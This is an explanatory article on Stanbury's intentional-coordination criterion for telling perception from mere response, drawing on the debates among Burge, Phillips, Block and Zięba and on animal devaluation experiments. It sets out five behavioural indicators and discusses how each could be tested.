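# Intentional coordination as a test for whether an animal or AI system perceives

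## What separates perceiving from merely responding

To perceive is to take in one's surroundings through the senses, such as by seeing a car, hearing a bell or tasting salt. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about which creatures and machines perceive, because many things respond to their surroundings but only some seem to perceive anything. Intentional coordination is one proposed test for distinguishing perceiving from merely responding. Roughly, a system passes if it can use what it represents to control its actions in pursuit of its own goals.

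Perceiving must involve more than responding to light. A pupil narrows when a lamp comes on, an automatic door opens when the infrared light returning to its sensor changes, and a pedestrian who sees a car coming waits for it to pass before crossing the road. In each case, light comes in and something changes as a result. Yet hardly anyone doubts that the pedestrian perceives the car, while few people would say the door perceives a customer. The pupil is a harder case because it belongs to someone who does perceive.

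In *Consciousness and Criterion* (2016), the philosopher Ian Phillips describes a view, not uncommon among vision scientists, that seeing occurs whenever nerve cells convert light at the retina into signals. On that view, even the pupil reflex involves seeing. In *Do we have Unconscious Perception?* (2020), the thesis that introduced the test, Stanbury borrows the philosopher Fred Dretske's reply that if perception only had to be sensory, it would be banal, since even an allergic reaction carries sensory information. On more demanding accounts, whether something perceives depends on what the signals represent, and for whom.

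### Representation, content and constancy

A representation is an internal state that carries information about something. Its content is the way it presents that thing, for instance as a car that is 1.8 metres wide and getting nearer.

The philosopher Tyler Burge, whose work frames most of this debate, thinks that carrying information is not enough for representation in the sense that matters to psychology. The earliest states in a visual system correlate with features of the environment and have the function of doing so, but in *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) denies that they have accuracy conditions, meaning a way the world would have to be for the state to be correct. He calls these states registration and reserves "perceptual" for states that can be accurate or inaccurate. According to a review of his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge's view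 is that we can describe a thermostat as representing the room as being at 19 degrees, and as mistaken when the room is at 21, but that this explains nothing about the thermostat that its physical workings don't already explain.

In a rival tradition, which Burge associates with Dretske and Ruth Millikan, much simpler sensory states can be in error. On this view, a sensory state is correct when it helps the organism do what its biology requires and incorrect when it hinders this, and there is no sharp break between an amoeba's sensitivity to light and human sight. Burge replies with the example of a predator detector that fires too often. Suppose the false alarms also make the animal stronger and more agile. The detector then misrepresents the surroundings while improving the animal's chances of survival, so misrepresenting the surroundings must be different from failing biologically. The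 example is effective against equating the two, but it does not settle which sensory states can be accurate or inaccurate. For that, Burge turns to perceptual constancy.

Perceptual constancy is the capacity to represent a thing or property as the same although the stimulation at the senses changes. Size is the easiest case to work through. Take a car 1.8 metres wide that is 60 metres from the pedestrian. The angle it fills at the eye depends on its width *w* and its distance *d*:

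θ = 2 arctan(*w* / 2*d*)

At 60 metres, the car spans an angle of about 1.7 degrees at the pedestrian's eye. At 15 metres, it spans about 6.9 degrees, so its image on the retina is roughly four times as wide. Yet the pedestrian sees the car as having come closer while staying the same size.

The angle alone could not have delivered that result. A model car 18 centimetres wide at a distance of 6 metres also fills 1.7 degrees, and so do countless other combinations of width and distance. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem. To get from the angle to the width, the visual system needs some estimate of distance, in effect turning the formula round:

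*w* = 2*d* tan(θ / 2)

The system calculates a width of 1.8 metres for a car that spans 1.7 degrees at 60 metres, and the same width when the car spans 6.9 degrees at 15 metres. If the distance estimate is wrong, the width will be wrong too. A car at 60 metres that the system places at 80 metres comes out 2.4 metres wide. The system's state can therefore be mistaken about the car, rather than just being a stronger or weaker signal. The same dependence on distance produces the illusion in the Ames room, a distorted room built to look rectangular, where people in two of the corners look very different in size because viewers misjudge how far away they are.

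Some brain damage appears to remove the capacity but leave a response intact. Monkeys with lesions in V2, a visual area next to the primary visual cortex, respond to the size of the image on the retina (the angle in the example) and not to the size of the object (the width). *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered* (Phillips, 2018), which cites these experiments, suggests that the animals have trouble coding distance.

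Colour and shape have similar constancies. A surface keeps its apparent colour as the lighting changes, and a plate looks round from the side as well as from above. Burge holds that constancies are certainly sufficient for perceptual representation, and he conjectures that they are also necessary.

### Burge's three conditions

Burge defines perception as "objective sensory representation by the individual". The definition breaks down into three conditions, which Stanbury and most other participants in the debate use as a checklist:

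- The state is sensory. It begins with stimulation of a sense organ. A memory of a car or a guess that one is coming does not qualify.
- The state involves constancy. This is what Burge means by "objective": the state represents something out in the environment and not merely the pattern of stimulation at the eye or ear.
- The state is individual-level. It belongs to the whole person or animal and not only to a part, such as the visual system.

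Philosophers often call individual-level states personal-level and contrast them with subpersonal ones, a distinction Daniel Dennett introduced in 1969. In his example, a complete account of an injured person's nerve signals would explain every movement of their body but leave out the pain, because pain belongs to the person, not the nerves. Beliefs, desires and intentions also belong to the person, while the firing of cells in the visual cortex is subpersonal. The distinction applies to animals too, although "personal" is then an odd word for it.

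For perception, Stanbury uses an example from the philosopher Zoe Drayson. For someone to see depth, their visual system has to find points in the two retinal images that correspond to the same part of the scene. One way is to detect sharp changes in light intensity, which tend to occur at the edges of objects. The visual system then calculates the disparity between the matching points and combines it with the distance between the eyes and the angle of gaze to recover a three-dimensional layout. A pedestrian just sees that one car is nearer than another, without doing any of this. Stanbury compares the visual system to the gears of a clock, which enable the clock to tell the time but do not tell it themselves. The psychologists Werner Klotz and Odmar Neumann make the point with a sneeze. Pepper in the nose can trigger one, but nobody concludes that the reflex centre in the brain perceives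 the pepper.

Burge accepts that these processes are automatic and that the individual neither carries them out nor has access to them. But he claims that the state they produce, such as a perception of a car at a certain distance, is a state of the whole animal, because whole animals use such states to eat, navigate, mate and escape.

Constancy does not guarantee perception by an individual. Burge allows that some representations with constancy belong only to a subsystem of the brain. As Phillips points out in *Consciousness and Criterion*, Burge counts a representation as the individual's when it connects in the right way with what the whole individual does, above all with the guidance of action. The philosopher Ned Block disagrees on a detail. He denies that a perceptual representation can belong to a subsystem alone, so for him attribution to the individual is already part of what makes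 a representation perceptual. Attribution here means judging that a state or movement belongs to the individual and not merely to one of its parts.

Burge's conditions sort the opening cases fairly well. The pedestrian's state is sensory, represents the car as constant in size and is plainly the pedestrian's own. A simple infrared door has a sensor, but it responds to a change in the returning light and doesn't represent a customer as the same size at two distances. The pupil reflex starts from the retina, but adjusting to brightness requires no constancy, and narrowing the pupil isn't something the person does. A door with a camera and modern image-recognition software would be harder to classify, because it might well track an object across changes in its image. We would then have to decide whether there is an individual that the representation belongs to.

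### Why the individual-level condition came to matter

None of Burge's conditions mentions experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, as there is for the pedestrian who sees a red car. Block distinguishes this from access consciousness, which a state has if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of speech and action. In *Perception* (2014), Burge lists consciousness and representation as two marks of mind and builds his account of perception on representation. If he is right, whether perception can occur without phenomenal consciousness is a question for experiment.

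An older tradition holds that perception cannot be unconscious. G. E. Moore thought of perceiving as a way of being conscious, much as being red is a way of being coloured, and on that view "unconscious perception" is close to a contradiction. Phillips has some sympathy with this tradition, but his main argument does not depend on it. He grants Burge's conditions for perception and asks whether any experiment has found an unconscious state that meets them. He thinks the experiments face a dilemma.

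In one group of studies, people deny seeing a stimulus but can still tell, when made to choose, where it was or what it looked like. But they may deny seeing it out of caution. Phillips imagines paying a volunteer $1 for every correct report that a stimulus was present and charging $100 for every false one. The volunteer will soon start saying "no" to quite detectable stimuli, yet few would think the money has changed what the volunteer experiences. Participants in real experiments have subtler reasons to be cautious, especially when what they see is faint.

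Other studies avoid this problem by using stimuli that people cannot detect even when forced to choose, and looking for an indirect effect. Phillips's objection to these studies concerns the individual-level condition. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (Phillips and Block, 2016), he discusses an experiment by Liam Norman, Kathleen Akins and Robert Kentridge. Volunteers had to name the colour of a patch that appeared just after another patch, the prime, which they could not detect. Because the lighting changed between the two, the prime could match the later patch in surface colour or in the wavelengths it reflected, but not both. Responses were about 25 milliseconds faster when the surface colours matched.

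This result is evidence of colour constancy, because the effect follows surface colour through a change of lighting. Phillips accepts it as arguably good evidence of objective representation without consciousness, but he denies that it shows perception by the volunteer. The prime may only have made the visual system quicker at processing that colour, so that the volunteer saw the next patch sooner, without the representation of the prime ever leaving the visual system. A sensory state can therefore involve constancy and be unconscious without being unconscious perception, which also requires that the state belong to the individual.

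Phillips and Block agree that perception has to be individual-level, but they disagree about how to identify it. Phillips considers a representation's role, particularly whether it is available to "central, coordinating agency", his placeholder for whatever subsystems underlie an individual's genuine actions. If it isn't available, he says, there is no positive reason to attribute the representation to the individual. Block denies that perception has to involve central agency. He thinks content counts as well as role, and that a response which reflects a person's values or understanding is good evidence that the person, and not just a part, is perceiving. His main example is an experiment in which images that viewers reported not seeing drew or repelled their attention roughly in line with their sexual preferences.

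Phillips objects that pupils also react differently to erotic images depending on a person's preferences, and that it is natural to regard pupil responses as automatic. Block calls this view outdated and cites a 2015 review by Paola Binda and Scott Murray, which found that the pupil's response to light also reflects attention, context and mental imagery. He is right that the reflex is less simple than it looks. But attention's influence on the pupil does not show that people can use what drives their pupils for anything they want to do, which is closer to what Phillips is asking about. Their exchange ends without an agreed way of deciding when a representation is the individual's own.

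### Stanbury's test and its standing

Craig Stanbury's thesis offers a criterion to fill that gap. Stanbury argues that a representation belongs to the individual if and only if its content is available for intentional coordination, in which the whole creature or system uses that content to control its actions in pursuit of its goals. "Intentional" here has its everyday sense of meaning to do something. Philosophers also use the word for the property of being about something, and Stanbury discusses that sense too.

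Under this criterion, a perceiver must be able to coordinate its behaviour with respect to what it perceives, but need not be doing so. Someone watching traffic from a bench is not coordinating anything with respect to the cars, but could get up and avoid them, point them out or count them. The argument for treating this kind of control as the mark of the individual rests on an analogy with responsibility. To make the idea observable, the thesis adds five indicators, each of which is evidence of intentional coordination but not proof on its own.

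Stanbury first applies the criterion within Burge's framework. He grants that the disputed cases are sensory and, to avoid arguing the point, that they involve constancy, but he concludes that they fail at the individual level. In his last chapter, which discusses spiders and artificial intelligence, he leaves Burge's framework and proposes that the appearance of intentional coordination is what sets perception apart. This would make perception a manifest kind, one whose members are identified by how they appear. Stanbury therefore uses intentional coordination first to check one of Burge's conditions and later to replace all of them. A result that matters for the first use need not matter for the second.

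The test's support comes from philosophical argument and from the published debate on which it builds. Monash University lists Stanbury's thesis as a 2020 Master of Arts thesis, with the philosopher Tim Bayne as principal supervisor. The thesis draws on other people's experiments and reports no trial of the indicators on animals, patients or machines. Web searches for a journal version, a reply or a later application found only the thesis and the university's record of it. Searches miss things, so this is weak evidence that nobody has taken up the test, but there is no sign of the independent checking that an established psychological or clinical measure would have.

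Researchers still debate whether perception can be unconscious. *Does unconscious perception really exist?*, by Peters, Kentridge and colleagues including Phillips and Block, discussed the question in 2017. In a later reply to critics, Phillips addresses the claim that unconscious perception is the default view in psychology and that sceptics bear the burden of proof. *Does perceiving require perceptual experience?*, published in the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology* in 2022, reconsiders whether the uptake of certain visual information is an achievement of the individual. It also examines Block's proposal to look for unconscious perceiving in everyday reaching and grasping.

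## Why control of action is taken as the mark of the individual

Stanbury's criterion makes ownership of a representation depend on control. Control is not obviously what decides who is perceiving, since people see many things they do nothing about. Stanbury approaches the question through responsibility, whose link with control is more familiar.

### From control to attribution

Two of his main cases come from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who used them in a theory of moral responsibility. In one, a captain steers a ship towards a harbour because there are good reasons to dock there rather than on a rocky shore. Because the captain controls the ship's course, the captain is responsible for it, and we attribute it to the captain. Then the rudder breaks, or the wind becomes too strong to steer against. The captain is no longer responsible for where the ship goes, and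 we attribute its course to the wind.

In the other case, a scientist secretly implants a chip in a person's brain that makes them do whatever the scientist wants, including commit murder. The person's visual system still works, and the chip uses its representations to guide the person's body. But the person isn't responsible for the murder, and Stanbury thinks we wouldn't attribute it to them either. He concludes that a representation guiding a person's movements is the person's own only if they can control that guidance.

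Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. An individual who controls a piece of behaviour is responsible for it.
2. Behaviour that an individual is responsible for is attributable to that individual.
3. When something bypasses the individual's control, as the wind and the chip do, attribution lapses along with responsibility.
4. An individual has the relevant kind of control over a representation's influence when its content is available for intentional coordination.
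5. A representation is therefore attributable to the individual if and only if its content is available for intentional coordination.

The steps give unequal support to the two claims in "if and only if", that control is sufficient for attribution and that it is necessary. Steps 1 and 2 lead from control to attribution, so they support sufficiency. To show necessity, Stanbury has to argue from attribution to control. He could do this most naturally by saying that we are responsible for everything attributable to us, but he stays neutral on that in a footnote. The necessity claim therefore rests on step 3, a generalisation from the cases.

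The cases make a good argument for distinguishing movements that are ours from movements that aren't, but they give less support to the further conclusion that control decides which representations are ours. A captain whose rudder has broken still sees the harbour, and someone under the chip's control might see the victim perfectly well and be horrified. Stanbury can accommodate this, because the captain could still use the sight of the harbour to estimate its distance or warn the crew, so the content remains available for intentional coordination. But then losing control of a movement need not affect whose perception it is.

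### Guidance by the individual and guidance within it

Stanbury objects that Burge and Block write as if there were only one kind of action guidance. He distinguishes guidance by the individual from guidance by a mechanism inside the individual. Someone making a coffee can use what they see to add more milk, let the drink cool or give it to somebody else. When the same person walks into a dim room, their pupils widen, but the information responsible may never get beyond the mechanism that controls the pupils. Stanbury and Phillips both quote the philosopher Harry Frankfurt on this point: "his pupils dilate, but he does not dilate them."

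Behaviour can begin automatically and then come under the individual's control. Stanbury imagines a new vegetarian who smells bacon in a café and reaches for it by reflex, then remembers that they have given up meat and steers away. He considers what the individual could do with the content, however the movement started. Here the smell was available to the person, who could use it to change course. If they had only been able to react, Stanbury would attribute the movement to their component parts.

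An individual can have this kind of control over an action without being morally responsible for it. An addict may crave a drug so badly that we would not blame them for taking it. Yet to get it they may have to reverse into a difficult parking space, and to inject it they must guide a needle into a vein, watching and adjusting as they go. Stanbury counts these actions as the addict's own because they would fail without the addict's control, and he says the same of a cheetah that assesses when and how to catch a gazelle. If control required moral responsibility, the criterion would exclude every animal that we do not hold morally responsible.

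The addict and the person with the chip are alike in that both may end up doing something they reject. But the chip controls how the person acts, whereas the craving only gives the addict a goal, and the addict works out how to reach it. Suppose the scientist built a different chip that only produced an irresistible urge to kill and left the person to plan the murder. To be consistent with his view of the addict, Stanbury would have to attribute this murder to the person while denying that they were to blame. Intentional coordination, as he uses the term, is mainly control over how to pursue a goal, and an individual can have it without having chosen the goal.

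Content can be available to an individual for controlling action even when the individual isn't using it. Stanbury compares this availability to the fragility of a glass. Padding stops the glass from shattering but leaves it just as fragile. Similarly, a locked-in patient, who is almost completely paralysed, can have content available without being able to move.

### The rival criteria

Burge sets the weakest requirement for control. In the passages that Phillips quotes, a sensory state belongs to the individual if it can initiate action by the individual, such as eating, navigating or mating. The action need not be voluntary, and Burge holds that ducking can be an individual's action even when the individual is trying not to duck. Phillips finds this hard to reconcile with Burge's claim that we do not normally attribute saccades, the rapid jumps of the eyes, to individuals. Both ducking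 and saccades are involuntary in some situations but not in others. If ducking counts as the individual's action even when the individual cannot stop it, something other than control has to explain why saccades don't.

Phillips looks for a criterion that is neither too strict nor too loose. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that sensory input belongs to the person only when it feeds into a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. People plausibly cannot reason about a stimulus they cannot detect, so on Evans's view experiments with undetectable stimuli could never show unconscious perception. A purely causal criterion would be too loose, because individuals depend causally on their subsystems all the time, and almost any state of the visual system would count as theirs. Phillips settles on availability to central coordinating agency, which he treats as our best evidence that a representation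 is the individual's.

An experiment by Michael Snodgrass, Howard Shevrin and colleagues illustrates what Phillips thinks this requirement excludes. They flashed one of four words, such as "pain" or "rose", for a thousandth of a second, too briefly for anyone to detect, and asked volunteers to name it. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time. Volunteers who preferred to look hard for any trace of the word were right about 28% of the time when told to do so, but only 22 to 23% of the time when told to say the first word that came to mind. The hidden words evidently affected their answers. But the volunteers were trying to answer correctly under both instructions, and under the second the effect worked against their efforts. Phillips concludes that the words influenced these people without being something they could use, and that the improvement under the first instruction only happened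 to match what they wanted.

Central coordinating agency is only a placeholder, so applying Phillips's criterion requires some other way to tell a person's actions from things that merely happen in them. Stanbury's criterion also requires this, because it identifies an individual's representations through the individual's control of action. This replaces the problem of attributing perception with the problem of attributing action, which is progress only if action is easier to recognise. Stanbury proposes his five indicators as a way to recognise it.

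Besides the experiment about sexual preferences, Block cites another in his debate with Phillips to support his appeal to a person's values and understanding. Liad Mudrik and Christof Koch briefly showed people pictures that they reported not seeing. Some of the pictures were absurd, such as one of a person drinking from a football. Volunteers were slower to judge that a visible picture was normal if the hidden one had been absurd. Recognizing that a football is the wrong thing to drink from seems to draw on what a person knows about footballs, and Block infers that the hidden picture engaged the person's own cognition.

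Stanbury replies that values are neither necessary nor sufficient for attribution. An addict who wants to quit still sees the drug, although the sight of it does not reflect that wish. A moth might want to fly towards a light, but its response could match that desire and still be a reflex. Neither example quite answers Block's claim that a match with values or understanding is a reason for attribution, and Stanbury himself allows that values can be a useful indicator. Phillips has a better objection to the evidence from sexual preferences. Experimenters cannot change a volunteer's preferences from one trial to the next, so they can show that a response is correlated with a preference, but not that the preference plays a part each time the response occurs.

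In *Unconscious Perception and Central Coordinating Agency*, the philosophers Shepherd and Mylopoulos try to clarify Phillips's notion of availability. They propose that a representation is available to central coordinating agency if the agent can exploit it for guidance. This requires the representation to be disposed to contribute to the agent's control of behaviour. It must do so partly because it is "coherently sensitive" to the states involved in that control, such as intentions, or because those states are coherently sensitive to it. The agent need not be able to use the representation for anything else or to prevent its effect.

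In a 1991 experiment by Umberto Castiello and colleagues, participants reached for a target that suddenly jumped to a new position, and said "tah!" when they became aware of the jump. Their hands began to correct more than 300 milliseconds before they spoke, although part of that delay must be the time it takes to say a word. Shepherd and Mylopoulos consider such corrections among the most promising evidence for unconscious states that belong to the individual, because they help the person do what they are trying to do. Phillips and Stanbury instead attribute fast corrections of this kind to an automatic subsystem.

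Shepherd and Mylopoulos respond that automatic behaviour can still be the agent's. Skilled people deliberately train reflex-like habits because those habits are useful. Following the philosopher Wayne Wu, they also point out that a single movement can be automatic in some respects and controlled in others. When someone intentionally reaches for a target, the force, speed and path of the hand may still be automatic.

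This is a problem for anyone who infers that a process is not the individual's because it is automatic. But Shepherd and Mylopoulos's condition may be too broad. A wider pupil helps a person see in a dim room, and attention, which they list among the states involved in control, also influences the pupil. The signal that widens the pupil might therefore count as the person's own, which Frankfurt's example was supposed to rule out. Whether it does depends on what makes a contribution coherent, which their definition does not specify.

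### Whether the conditions are necessary

The proposals also differ in how strong a connection they claim between their condition and attribution.

| Proposal | A representation is the individual's if | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Burge | it can initiate action by the individual | Sufficient |
| Phillips | it is available to central coordinating agency | Best evidence, not a necessary condition |
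| Block | it reflects the individual's values or understanding | A reason for attribution |
| Shepherd and Mylopoulos | it is disposed to contribute coherently to the individual's control | Sufficient |
| Stanbury | its content is available for intentional coordination | Necessary and sufficient |

The philosopher Zięba (2024), in *Unconscious Perception, Action, and the Problem of Attribution*, argues that Phillips draws a conclusion that his modest claim cannot support. Slightly shortened, Zięba's reconstruction of Phillips's reasoning is:

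1. Genuine actions are the output of central coordinating agency.
2. If someone consciously intends, decides, plans or wills to do something, that is a good reason to regard it as a genuine action.
3. When an undetectable stimulus affects behaviour, the person does not consciously intend, decide, plan or will the effect.
4. The best explanation is that the unconscious representation is unavailable to central coordinating agency, so it cannot guide genuine action.
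5. Personal and subpersonal states are sharply distinct, and perception is personal. Since there is no good reason to regard the unconscious representation as personal, it is not perception.

Zięba objects to the move from step 3 to step 4. Step 2 gives a sufficient condition for genuine action, and according to Zięba, Phillips confirmed in conversation that he does not claim it is necessary. A behaviour that fails the condition may still be a genuine action, and there may be other reasons to think it is.

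Zięba goes further and says that failing the condition is no reason at all to deny that the representation guides action. This is too strong, because if conscious intention makes a behaviour more likely to be a genuine action, its absence must make the behaviour at least slightly less likely to be one. How much less depends on how often people act without consciously intending to, which Zięba thinks they do constantly.

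Phillips could reply by appealing to *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021), which argues that we should assume all perception is conscious until someone provides convincing evidence otherwise. His main reason is simplicity, since a single conscious signal seems to explain both what people can discriminate and what they report in a wide range of tasks. This is a reasonable starting point for asking whether a second, unconscious signal exists. It helps less in deciding whose the unconscious representations are, because there Phillips grants for the sake of argument that they exist and denies only that they are the person's. Calling them subpersonal does not reduce the number of states that psychologists have to posit.

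Zięba argues that if Phillips strengthened step 2 to say that action requires conscious intention, it would conflict with step 5. If there is a sharp distinction between personal and subpersonal states, it should apply to action as well as perception, and we should then recognise actions by how people ordinarily experience and describe them. By that standard, people perform many actions they never consciously intended. They tap their feet, hum, fidget and drum their fingers, and often notice only after some time. Zięba contrasts foot-tapping, which is something a person does, with lurching forward when a bus suddenly stops, which happens to them.

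Zięba doubts that every case of foot-tapping involves a conscious intention too brief to remember, and points to the "intelligent reflexes" of skilled athletes, who select and launch the right response without consciously choosing it. We still credit the athlete with the shot. Bayne, Stanbury's supervisor, has argued that volition is essentially conscious. If he is right, there are no unconscious decisions for a hidden stimulus to influence. But foot-tapping could still be an action without volition, which is enough for Zięba's argument.

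Stanbury avoids the first part of the objection because he openly claims that his condition is necessary. The second part doesn't directly apply to him either, because he requires content to be available for intentional coordination, not a conscious intention for every act. A person tapping their foot can stop, slow down or switch to the other foot, and Zięba agrees that they are free to stop at any moment.

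This defence depends on how broadly we read "available". Someone who has not noticed their foot tapping has to turn their attention to it before they can do anything about it. If content counts as available whenever a shift of attention would make it usable, some representations that are unconscious at the time may count as the individual's, and Stanbury's criterion would allow more unconscious perception than he intends. If content has to be usable without that shift, he must say either that idle foot-tapping is not the person's action or that the representation guiding it is not the person's.

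Stanbury and Zięba have a more basic disagreement about whether the states that guide a person's action must also be the person's. Zięba assumes that they must. On Zięba's account, a representation helps guide an action if its content helps to make rational sense of why the action happened or how the person carried it out. The target's new position makes sense of the change in the hand's path, so the representation of that position helps guide the reach. Stanbury holds that the reach can be the person's while the correction comes from a mechanism inside them.

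Stanbury's cases do not settle this. The storm and the chip take away control of the whole movement, whereas someone reaching for a jumping target controls the reach but not every detail of it. If Wu is right, most skilled action is like this. Stanbury still needs to argue that a representation is not a person's own if they could not have put it to some other use, even when it serves their goal within their own action. Zięba's objection therefore does not undermine Stanbury's criterion as a sufficient condition, but it makes the claim that the criterion is necessary look underdefended.

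### Conscious content that nobody can use

Block's view that phenomenal consciousness can overflow cognitive access raises a different challenge to the necessity claim. On this view, people can experience more than they can think about, report or act on. If Block is right, and experience always belongs to the whole person, then some personal-level content is not available for intentional coordination.

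Research on inattentional blindness suggests what such content might be. In experiments by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, volunteers who were busy judging the arms of a cross often failed to report something else on the screen. They may not have seen it, may have seen it but not thought it worth mentioning, or may have been able to notice it had they attended differently. According to Phillips, Block suggests they may instead have consciously experienced the stimulus but, without attention, it was inaccessible to cognition. Only on Block's interpretation would the volunteers have had an experience they could not use.

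Stanbury first replies that the objector has the burden of proof, because it is far from clear that consciousness overflows access. He cites a 2007 paper by Sid Kouider and colleagues, who call the separation of experience from access largely speculative and possibly beyond scientific investigation. That is a fair reason not to treat overflow as established. But if experiments cannot show that overflow occurs, they may also be unable to show that it never occurs, and it must never occur if Stanbury's condition is necessary and all experience is personal-level.

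In his second reply, Stanbury accepts that, in rare cases, consciousness might not be at the individual level. An overflowing experience would then be conscious without being the individual's, and so would not count as perception by that individual. He admits that this suggestion is bold and that not everyone will accept it. It also raises a serious problem, because on the definition he takes from Nagel, every experience has a subject, so one that doesn't belong to the individual would need some other subject. Dennett's example of pain raises the same problem, since people feel pain whether or not they can do anything with it.

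## The five indicators and how each could be checked

Stanbury offers his five indicators as a starting point that others may revise. The case that a system perceives is stronger when it satisfies more of them and satisfies them more fully. He later assigns points to each indicator. He illustrates them with Person A, an imaginary man running through a city full of cars, buses and pedestrians to reach the far side of a busy block.

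| Indicator | What it requires | What Person A does |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | The content combines with other things the individual knows, remembers and wants | He sees white stripes on the road, knows that they give pedestrians right of way, and realises that the slowing cars are braking |
| Flexible behaviour | The individual can use the content in different ways as the situation demands | He stops suddenly for one traffic light and slows down gradually for another |
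| Goal-directed behaviour | The individual acts because it expects the action to bring about something it wants | He follows a plan that he knows will get him across the block |
| No contradiction or bypassing (the power of veto) | The content does not drive behaviour independently of the individual or against its intentions | He feels an urge to run across the road but holds back because the light is red |
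| Self-prompting | The individual starts to use the content without anyone telling it to | He chooses the goal himself and sets off when the light turns green |

Few people would deny that Person A perceives, but we know what he knows, wants and decides only because Stanbury tells us. Someone watching from the pavement would see a man who stops at red lights and runs at green ones, and a much simpler system could do that. To check an indicator, an experimenter has to think of the simplest mechanism that would produce the same behaviour, then find a situation in which that mechanism would behave differently. Stanbury doesn't propose such experiments, but animal psychologists have developed several suitable ones.

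Person A is also a demanding model. Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that philosophers tend to take human intentional action as their standard case, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. An animal might satisfy an indicator without doing anything much like crossing a city.

### Integration

Stanbury explains integration with the example of agreeing to meet a friend at a bar in Melbourne at 5pm on Friday. To understand the arrangement, you have to know that turning up on Thursday would be wrong, that neither of you will be in Brisbane at the time, and that you will need money for drinks. He thinks that combining so many pieces of knowledge is characteristic of a whole person rather than a single pathway in the brain.

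An individual shows evidence of integration if it reaches a conclusion that requires both what it currently senses and something it learned elsewhere. Guessing, denying that anything is there, and being surprised by its own success count against integration.

A learned association could imitate integration. After enough repetitions, a system might walk forward whenever it detects white stripes and slowing cars together, without knowing anything about right of way. An experimenter could distinguish the two by changing what the individual knows while keeping the scene the same. Suppose Person A hears on the radio that drivers in this city ignore pedestrian crossings. If he integrates what he sees with what he knows, he will hesitate at the next set of stripes. A system relying on the association alone would keep walking forward until several near misses had weakened the association. To test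 animals, an experimenter can let them learn something in one place that changes the significance of what they encounter in another.

### Flexible behaviour

The person making coffee in the earlier example can use what they see in several ways. If someone can only say which side the cup is on when forced to choose, Stanbury concludes that the content is not available for flexible use. He also draws on Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, to describe flexibility as building a model of how stimuli, actions and outcomes are related, anticipating events, and making decisions on the fly. In their paper, this describes model-based learning, which is only one way of being flexible. An animal could respond to a stimulus in many ways without having such a model.

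A large collection of reflexes could look flexible if each had its own trigger. To rule this out, experimenters can vary the animal's state as well as the stimulus. *Invertebrate behavior* describes research on fruit flies that decide whether, what and when to eat based partly on how full they are. If the same food leads to different behaviour in a hungry fly and a full one, a fixed pairing of stimulus and response cannot be the whole explanation.

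Even a thermostat's response depends on more than the current temperature. The philosopher Susan Hurley notes in *Making sense of animals* that a thermostat produces different outputs for the same target as circumstances change, and that the same output can serve different targets. A harder test is to take away the usual means of reaching the target. A thermostat whose heater has failed cannot warm the room another way, such as by closing a window. If an animal has always reached food by turning left and that way is now blocked, it might use the same sight of the food to climb over the barrier or go round it. The first attempt is the most informative, because after several attempts the animal may just have learned a new response.

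### Goal-directed behaviour

Stanbury takes his definition of goal-directed behaviour from Pennartz and colleagues. A representation of the expected consequences must drive the behaviour, and the behaviour must depend on knowledge that the action causes a desirable outcome. Habits, by contrast, are responses to a familiar situation that occur regardless of the outcome's current value. Following Dennett, Stanbury treats surprise that an action worked as evidence that the behaviour was not goal-directed, because the surprised person evidently expected something else.

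The standard test in animals is outcome devaluation. Researchers train an animal to work for a reward, make the reward less valuable to it, and see whether it keeps working. They began using the procedure to identify habits in the 1980s, according to *Place vs. Response Learning*. Perhaps the most common way to devalue food is to pair it with an injection that makes the animal ill. Another is to let the animal have as much of the reward as it wants before the test. Researchers often withhold the reward during the test. Otherwise, the animal could learn by trial and error that its action now leads to something it doesn't want, and a change in its behaviour would not be evidence of what it already knew.

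In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026), 27 mice learned to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group then trained for two more days, and the other for seven, with a press earning a drink only after an unpredictable interval. Before each test, the mice could drink freely for 45 minutes. They were given the flavour they had worked for on one test day and the alternative flavour on the other. They then spent ten minutes with the lever but no rewards. The alternative flavour controlled for fullness, since the mice drank before both tests but had their fill of the flavour they worked for before only one.

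The researchers calculated a devaluation index from the number of presses after the mouse had drunk the flavour it worked for (*D*) and after it had drunk the other flavour (*V*):

index = *D* / (*D* + *V*)

A mouse that pressed 20 times on the first kind of day and 60 times on the second would score 0.25. A mouse that pressed 60 times on both would score 0.5, meaning that devaluation did not change how often it pressed.

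Mice with two days of training pressed significantly less for the devalued flavour, while mice with seven days showed no significant difference. The two groups also differed in an omission test, where the drink now arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the wait. The mice trained for two days pressed less, while those trained for seven kept pressing and got fewer drinks.

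Failure doesn't necessarily show a lack of perception. The overtrained mice could tell the lever that had produced drinks from one that never had, so it would be odd to conclude that they didn't perceive it. Manusky and colleagues also temporarily suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, and found that overtrained mice then responded to both devaluation and omission. This suggests that the mice still knew what pressing was for, but habit had stopped that knowledge from controlling their behaviour. Stanbury requires only that content be available, not that it be in use, although it is debatable whether knowledge counts as available if the animal can use it only after a brain intervention.

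People also fail some of the time. *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain* reports that volunteers responded for outcomes that had lost their value on about 10% of the relevant trials, and one volunteer did so on 64%. The volunteers' error rate when the outcome was still valuable was about 7%. A test that required perfect sensitivity to devaluation would exclude many ordinary perceivers.

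An animal may also pass the devaluation test without pursuing a goal. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* describes thirsty crickets that learned to prefer an odour after four pairings with water. The next day, after they had drunk their fill, the preference disappeared. In Pavlovian conditioning the reward follows the signal whatever the animal does, so the crickets may have been attracted to the odour because they expected water, without knowing that any action of theirs would produce it. More training made the preference resistant to devaluation. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* reports that conditioned approach was sensitive to devaluation in some rats but not in those that tended to approach the signal itself.

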